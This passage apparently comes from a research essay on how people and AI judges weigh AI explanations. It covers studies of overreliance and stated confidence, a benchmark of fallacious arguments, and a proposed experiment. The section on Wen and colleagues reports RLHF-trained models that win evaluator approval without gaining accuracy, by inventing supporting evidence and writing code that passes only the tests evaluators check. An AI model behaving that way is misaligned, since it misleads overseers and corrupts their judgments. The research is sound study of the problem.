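Explanations raised agreement with wrong answers as well as right ones, which Kim and colleagues call overreliance. People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers picked odd facts that most people guess wrong. Participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7, so how good an explanation seemed in this experiment was hardly evidence that the answer was right.

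In the last column, a person who always agreed with the 90% accurate system would be right 90% of the time, well above the 72% achieved with explanations. With such a system, people's main mistake would be to reject good answers. Theta was accurate only half the time, but the researchers didn't tell participants this or give them feedback. They introduced it as an internet-connected prototype with technology similar to ChatGPT's. Since they didn't ask how accurate participants thought it was, the agreement rates that look like overreliance could reflect reasonable trust in a system that was less accurate than it seemed.

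Sources helped in this experiment, where all of them were real and most were accurate. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. An unopened link is evidence that an answer is right only if the system is less likely to supply links with wrong answers, and here links came with right and wrong answers equally often.

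Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. None of Theta's explanations for right answers contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with the contradictory explanations less often than with the consistent wrong ones, but still 70% of the time. This looks more like a failure of reading or reasoning than the other results do, because a high opinion of the system is a weak reason to accept an answer that its own figures contradict.

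### What people think the system knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, came closer to measuring the evaluator's beliefs. They had 301 people read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and state the probability that each answer was correct. They then compared these judgments with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer.

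The study scored people and models by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. People who read the models' usual explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information the models had about which answers were doubtful.

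The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People's confidence followed the wording. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A system's stated confidence can therefore be evidence for its answer, if that confidence tracks how likely the system is to be right.

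Longer explanations made people more confident, but they told right answers from wrong ones no better after a long explanation (0.54) than after a bare statement of confidence (0.57). The researchers had set the length by instruction, so it carried no information about whether an answer was right. Outside the laboratory, length might carry such information if people who know a subject have more to say about it.

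Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. But the researchers had chosen questions to cover low and high model confidence roughly evenly, and the two models that answered them were right only 50% and 55% of the time. Someone who expected the system to do as well as it does on ordinary questions would have been too confident even if she had judged every explanation correctly. The researchers measured each participant's final belief, but not her belief before the explanation or how often she thought wrong answers came with good explanations. We therefore can't tell how much of the error came from the prior and how much from the weight people gave the explanations.

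Deferring to the model often helped participants in these experiments. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

### Training on approval in the laboratory

None of these experiments varied how a model was trained. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did so in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, training one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They didn't set out to make the models deceptive. For the passages, they rewarded answers that a second model predicted people would like. One version based these predictions on judgments of similar arguments, and another on general preferences recorded by visitors to a public website. For the programs, they rewarded passing the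 two simplest tests.

Thirty-five people evaluated answers about the passages, and 10 students evaluated the programs. Each judged answers from before and after the model's training without knowing which was which. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three set-ups, while accuracy barely changed. On passage questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators approved 41% of the earlier answers and 65% of the later ones. With the general preferences as the reward, approval of these wrong answers rose from 47% to 70%.

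For someone who treats an evaluator's approval as evidence, these numbers mean that the likelihood ratio of approval fell after training. If evaluators approved 75% of right answers both times (an assumption, for illustration), the ratio would have been 1.8 before training with the judgments of arguments and 1.15 after it. The trained models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the tests evaluators tended to try.

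It may have been rational for these evaluators to be convinced. They had three minutes for a passage of perhaps 3,800 words, which would take an ordinary reader about 15 minutes, so they had to rely largely on the model's argument. Nobody told them that some answers came from a model trained to win approval. This suggests that their expectations of how often a wrong answer comes with a good argument were outdated, but Wen and colleagues didn't ask about those expectations. The researchers did collect confidence ratings, and warn against reading them as probabilities because the payments discouraged evaluators from choosing 50%.

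The models Wen and colleagues studied were small even for 2024, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems. Those systems can be tested the same way, by checking whether approval rises more than accuracy. Looking inside the model may not be enough to detect the problem. A detector that had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs did no better than chance on the models in this study.

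### Models as evaluators

Developers also use language models to judge answers, and bad arguments can mislead these models in ways that resemble the human cases. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark for measuring this, called LoFa, with 1,952 factual questions and almost 19,500 arguments for wrong answers, each written to contain one of ten fallacies.

A model must first answer a question correctly and keep its answer when given the false claim without an argument. It then gets up to three fallacious arguments for the claim and answers the question again after each. One such argument is that silicon must be the most abundant element in the Earth's crust because sand is mostly silicon dioxide, when the right answer is oxygen. The score is the share of questions on which the model hasn't switched to the wrong answer after three arguments.

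On one of the four sets of questions, GPT-4 resisted appeals to authority in 39% of cases and circular arguments in 77%. DeepSeek-V3 resisted them in 74% and 97% of cases, respectively. On two other sets, GPT-4 resisted appeals to authority about 79% of the time, though it still resisted them less often than any other fallacy. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 resisted most fallacies 7 to 13 points more often, but it resisted appeals to authority slightly less often.

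A model that gives in to an appeal to authority hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. Shen and colleagues built their arguments by mixing real facts with forged ones that another model had invented to support the wrong answer. Suppose a model is 95% sure that the answer is oxygen, and each of three arguments cites a study that, if real, would favour silicon by a likelihood ratio of 10. If the model takes the studies as genuine, the three arguments together should cut its confidence in oxygen to about 2%, and it would be right to change its answer.

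But all three arguments come from one speaker, who may be making things up. If the model assigns an even chance that the speaker would argue for silicon whatever the truth, and otherwise would do so only if it were true, the arguments together have a likelihood ratio of 2, however many there are. The model should then still assign oxygen a probability of 90%. Whether it has overweighted the arguments depends on the probability it assigns to the speaker being honest, which the researchers didn't measure. They could separate the effect of the fallacy from the effect of the forged facts by presenting the same facts in a well-built argument. If models accepted the claim just as often, the fallacy would have had little effect.

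The researchers ran the closed models between May and July 2025, and newer ones may resist better. In the one family they tested at three sizes, the larger models resisted more often. A more lasting concern is that a judge trained on similar text may be convinced by the same wrong explanations as the model it judges, which would push the likelihood ratio for its approval towards 1.

### An experiment to separate the diagnoses

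A test would need to measure what each evaluator assumes, what is true, and what she concludes. It could use two versions of one system, with the invented rates from above. Version A gives convincing explanations for 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Version B gives them for 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. Both are right 60% of the time.

1. Each participant reads 60 answers from version A. For each one she says whether the explanation convinces her, and then learns whether the answer was right. This teaches her the rates and lets the researchers calculate the actual rates for her own judgments, since people differ in what they find convincing.
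2. She states how many answers in 100 are right, and how many right and wrong answers in 100 come with explanations that would convince her.
3. She judges 20 new answers without feedback, giving the probability that each is right before and after reading its explanation. A payment based on the squared distance from the truth makes it worth her while to report what she really believes.
4. The researchers switch to version B without announcing it to one group. They tell a second group that developers have trained the system to win approval. A third group reads 40 answers from version B and learns which were right.
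5. Everyone states the rates again and judges another 20 answers.

A participant whose trust in version A is well calibrated estimates that about 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its incorrect ones come with convincing explanations, and that an answer with a convincing explanation has a probability of about 0.82 of being correct. Participants who aren't told about version B will probably keep using these estimates, so they will be misled but not irrational. Alert participants may notice that more of the explanations now convince them and act on that.

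The third group's responses can best distinguish outdated assumptions from overweighting. About 16 of the 40 answers they see will be wrong, and about 14 of those will have convincing explanations, where the old rates would lead them to expect 5. Participants who now state rates near 95% for correct answers and 85% for wrong ones, and report about 0.63, had outdated assumptions that the evidence corrected. Participants who state the new rates and still report 0.82 are overweighting the explanations. Some may still state the old rates. Their conclusions would fit their assumptions, but they would have ignored evidence about the system, which is also a fault.

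The second group would show whether a general warning is useful without figures. Such a warning might lower trust too far, for instance to 0.5, which is below what the system's record alone supports.

If participants' average reports had a standard deviation of 0.2, a study with two groups of 25 would detect the difference between 0.82 and 0.63 about nine times in ten. A further group should make the judgments without stating any rates, because people who have just written down "95% and 85%" may adjust their answers to match. If that group reported 0.82 where the others reported 0.63, that would mean people know how to use the rates but don't think of them unprompted.

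Researchers could run models through the same steps and could also write the rates into the instructions. If a model repeats the 95% and 85% figures correctly but still reports 0.82, it is overweighting the explanations, and researchers can show this without studying its sources.
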